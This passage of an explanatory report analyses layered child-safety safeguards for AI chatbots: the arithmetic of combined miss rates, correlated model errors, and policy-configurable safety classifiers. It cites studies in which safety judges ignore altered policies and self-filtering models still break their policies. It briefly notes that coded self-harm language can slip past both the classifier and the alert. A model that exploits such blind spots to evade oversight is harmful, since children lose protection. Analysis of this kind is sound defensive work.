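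Wrongful blocks add up too. If the deployer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless exchanges and the household control wrongly blocks 10%, then where both apply the combined rate is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

or 14.5%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the miss rate at 60% uptake.) In a home with both layers, the household control stops another 17.5% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks another 9.5% of harmless ones. If 1 exchange in 100 is harmful, that means about 18 more harmful exchanges stopped in every 10,000, and 940 more harmless ones.

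A deployer can also combine two checks so that the system blocks an exchange only if both flag it. With the same rates, wrongful blocks would fall to 0.5%, but misses would rise to 47.5%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses two stages for subjects such as self-harm. A small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower model then reviews it. This works only if the classifier misses very little, because the slower model never reviews what the classifier doesn't flag.

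### When layers fail together

The household control in the example may need the deployer to recognise the child as a minor, just as the deployer's own teenage protections do. Suppose the age flag fails for 20% of minors, as some age-prediction systems might, and both layers then fail for them together. The share of harmful exchanges that gets through is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2325 = 0.386

or about 39%, up from 23%. This assumes that nothing else protects those children. Safeguards for all users would catch some of the exchanges, so the true figure would be lower.

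| Illustrative case | Harmful exchanges that get through, 10% uptake | Same, 60% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 23% | 14.5% |
| Both need an age flag that misses 20% of minors | 39% | 32% |
| Both need an age flag that misses 10% of minors | 31% | 23% |
| Only the deployer's layer needs the flag, which misses 20% | 37% | 23% |

Halving the flag's errors at 10% uptake does slightly more good than persuading half of all families to switch the control on. Making the household control independent of the flag has little effect at 10% uptake but a large one at 60%. The deployer could do this by treating any account a parent has linked as a minor's, regardless of the age it predicts, though the child could still open a second account.

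Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme version of the same arithmetic. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they will all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the rate stays at 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. The paper is a theoretical analysis of methods for keeping advanced AI systems safe, but one of its conclusions also applies here. A less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one that shares the others' weaknesses.

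If the deployer's first layer misses 25 of every 100 harmful exchanges, and it adds a second classifier that misses 20, including 15 that the first layer also missed, then 15 would still get through. If a home instead used a household control that misses 30% of what reaches it, only 7.5 would get through there.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company. It was also greater for more accurate models, even from different companies, so buying a second layer of safeguards from a competitor may help less than a deployer expects.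 The questions tested general knowledge, and errors about safety could overlap more or less.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from tests in which several models filtered their own replies. One was a Llama model whose safety training the researchers had removed. It gave helpful replies that broke the safety policy 34.3% of the time, both before and after filtering. For a Llama model with ordinary instruction training, filtering reduced the rate only from 17.9% to 16.1%. In these cases, having a model check its own replies was almost useless.

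A deployer can look for shared points of failure by listing what each layer depends on, such as the age flag, a signed-in account or a particular classifier. If every layer depends on the same thing, improving it may help more than adding another layer. Any control that acts on the conversation must depend partly on the deployer. But a phone's own time limit works without the deployer's age flag, and so does a crisis message that every user gets.

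Testers can also measure the layers together instead of multiplying their separate rates. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) sets out such a test. It compares ChatGPT with parental restrictions off and on, and counts the harmful replies let through and the harmless ones blocked.

### Safeguards that others can adjust

If families and schools are to influence the replies themselves, the deployer needs to apply different rules to different children without training a separate model for each. It can either train the chatbot to follow a safety policy supplied at the time of use, or give such a policy to a separate classifier.

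Zhang and colleagues developed a method of the first kind, in which the deployer adds a plain-language policy to the model's instructions saying what to allow and forbid. One of their example policies, for a video game company, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. They propose that the model's provider review and amend each policy before applying it, and that ordinary users not be able to write their own.

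To train the model, the researchers first sorted about 40,000 requests by the risks they involved, using eight categories such as violence and privacy violation. For each request, they generated several policies, some of which allowed its risks and some of which didn't. They then collected a range of replies to each request under each policy and gave every reply an error score. A permitted risk added a little to the score, failing to answer added more, and a forbidden risk added the most. A model trained on these scores should refuse only when it can't answer without breaking a rule. The researchers used the scores to create 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies, then trained the model first to imitate the better replies and then to prefer them to the worse ones.

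In a test with 200 requests and five policies written by specialists, human raters judged 77% of the specially trained model's replies helpful and within the policy, and another 8% helpful but in breach of it. For a similar model given the policy and five worked examples but not the special training, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%.

In a larger automated test, added flexibility made the model much more useful, but the model also broke the rules nearly three times as often. A standard safety-trained Llama model with worked examples gave helpful replies within the policy 28.6% of the time and helpful replies that broke it 1.8% of the time. After the new training, the figures were 52.0% and 5.2%. For policies covering risks left out of the training, the model broke the rules 8.0% of the time. The test requests were deliberately risky, so the model would break the rules less often in ordinary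 use, but a deployer shouldn't rely on such a model alone to enforce a floor.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a classifier that anyone can download. It takes a written policy and the text to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. The company that uses it then decides whether to block the text, send it to a reviewer or do nothing. An ordinary classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so its developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI trained the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based by rewarding the model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts.

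In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy in a set. GPT-5 Thinking, a general model, scored 43.2%. The test is strict because one error makes the whole text count as wrong. For example, if a set had five policies and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 47%. Still, a family with several rules would want all of them to work.

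OpenAI acknowledges that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than safety reasoning. The reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches.

In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney, quoted in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), said the policies "help set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". A small company can use them instead of writing its own, but any company can edit or ignore them, so they guarantee children a minimum level of protection only where a deployer enforces them.

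### Whether classifiers follow a changed policy

Later research has improved these methods but also cast doubt on how well they follow an unusual policy. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a model to score replies under whatever policy it is given, partly so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots. On the five policies from the earlier study, the model's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 94.6%, compared with 85.9% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

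The same researchers tested what happens when someone relaxes a rule. Under a strict policy, their model flagged 84% of the texts that broke a given rule. When they deleted the rule, it still flagged about 72%. When they replaced the rule with an explicit permission, the figure fell to about 14%. If a parent switches off a restriction, the deployer may therefore need to add an explicit permission to the classifier's policy, not just delete the rule.

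*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, and gave them altered policies to follow. Under one, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about sensitive subjects counted as unsafe. On one of the test sets, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the altered policies, but on average they changed about 5%. Measured against the normal policy, their accuracy was about the same whether or not they received that policy, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

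The judges could follow the instructions. With the labels "category 1" and "category 2" in place of "safe" and "unsafe", they changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most could also apply an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. They seem to fail to apply a policy mainly when it conflicts with their training about harm.

That resistance is useful for a floor, since nobody should be able to get a child's chatbot to treat coaching self-harm as safe. But it is a problem for families with unusual values, who might think they had changed the rules when the classifier was still applying the developer's. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges changed some verdicts when a policy was reworded without changing its meaning, so two parents who wanted the same thing could get different results.

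For now, parents would probably do better with a short menu of options than with a box for typing their own rules. The deployer could write the policy behind each option and test that it changes the replies as promised. A menu would also make the review that Zhang and colleagues propose practical, because no company could review millions of families' policies one by one. A school with an unusual need, such as teaching about wartime propaganda, could still ask for an individual policy.

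Speed may be easier to improve. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in an editable tree, from which its classifier picks the rules that apply. In tests on AI agents, its permission check cut the average review time per task from 4.8 seconds to 1.3. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) extends custom policies to images. Its tests include cases where the picture stays the same but a different policy requires a different verdict. *SpecAlign* (2026) uses the older method of preparing separate training data for each written specification, which might suit a large institution but is unlikely to suit a household.

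### Which harms suit which layer

The deployer should provide a minimum set of protections against grave harms that hardly anyone disputes, such as coaching in self-harm or sexual roleplay with a child, because only the deployer can reach nearly every child who uses its chatbot. Where adults would lose little, these protections should cover every user, so that they don't depend on the age flag. In the illustrative example, a deployer's layer that depends on the flag misses 40% of harmful exchanges on its own, compared with 25% for one that doesn't.

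The main difficulty with a floor is that people who agree about a harm can still disagree about individual cases. A rule against encouraging disordered eating could block an answer to the Muslim teenager's question about fasting, and no parent could correct the mistake. Deployers can reduce the problem by forbidding conduct instead of subjects. A chatbot could then discuss fasting but not coach a child to starve, though the model would still have to tell the two apart.

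Families' values differ on subjects such as contraception and religion. For these subjects, the deployer should set a default and let guardians adjust it, because guardians know the family's values but only the deployer can act on the conversation. Many of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted controls over conversations rather than broad limits on access or content. A school could choose from the same options for its own accounts.

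As with web filters, a parent could use the setting to keep a gay teenager from finding support. Giving parents no control would protect that teenager but override many reasonable families. A fair compromise would be to let parents decide how far the chatbot goes into opinion, romance and roleplay, while the deployer guarantees accurate health information and a way to reach outside help, whatever the parents choose. Some parents will object even to the health information, and a deployer that provides it has to accept that it is overruling them.

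Guardians are best placed to set time and access limits, with a locked default for families who set nothing. A parent knows when the child should sleep and can set a limit without reading any messages. The phone can enforce that limit across every chatbot app, even if a deployer has mistaken the child for an adult. Schools can also limit access on their own devices during lessons.

However, a phone's time limit blocks idle chat and crisis conversations alike. If the phone has closed the app by midnight, a girl who wants to die can't write to it for help. A deployer that enforces quiet hours itself could still show her a helpline number and let her finish the conversation. The deployer's limit therefore seems safer for a teenager with known mental health problems, even though the teenager can escape it by changing services. For a nine-year-old, the phone's limit is probably better.

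Alerts need both the deployer and an adult nearby, and their arithmetic is different. When two layers block harmful messages, either can succeed alone. An alert works only if every step does. Suppose 10% of teenagers have a linked guardian, the system detects 75% of dangerous situations, and 80% of guardians read the alert in time. The share of dangerous situations in which an adult gets a timely warning is

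0.10 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.06

or 6%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 8%, while 60% uptake would raise it to 36%. For blocking, a better deployer's layer was the easier gain, but for alerts nothing helps much until more children have an adult who can receive one. For school accounts, a member of staff can fill that role.

The alert may also fail when the chatbot's reply does. If both rely on the same classifier, a teenager who describes self-harm in a private code could get neither a helpline number nor a call from a parent. A second check that analyzes several conversations together might catch some of what the classifier misses.

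Even a reliable alert could do harm if teenagers stop confiding in the chatbot because they know it may alert a parent. They would lose the chatbot's advice as well as the alert, and might turn to a service with neither. Keeping the alerts secret would be worse, since a teenager who found out after one was sent might never trust such a service again. Deployers should reserve alerts for serious danger and explain beforehand what triggers them. Deployers could then check whether teenagers with linked accounts mention self-harm less often after reading the explanation.
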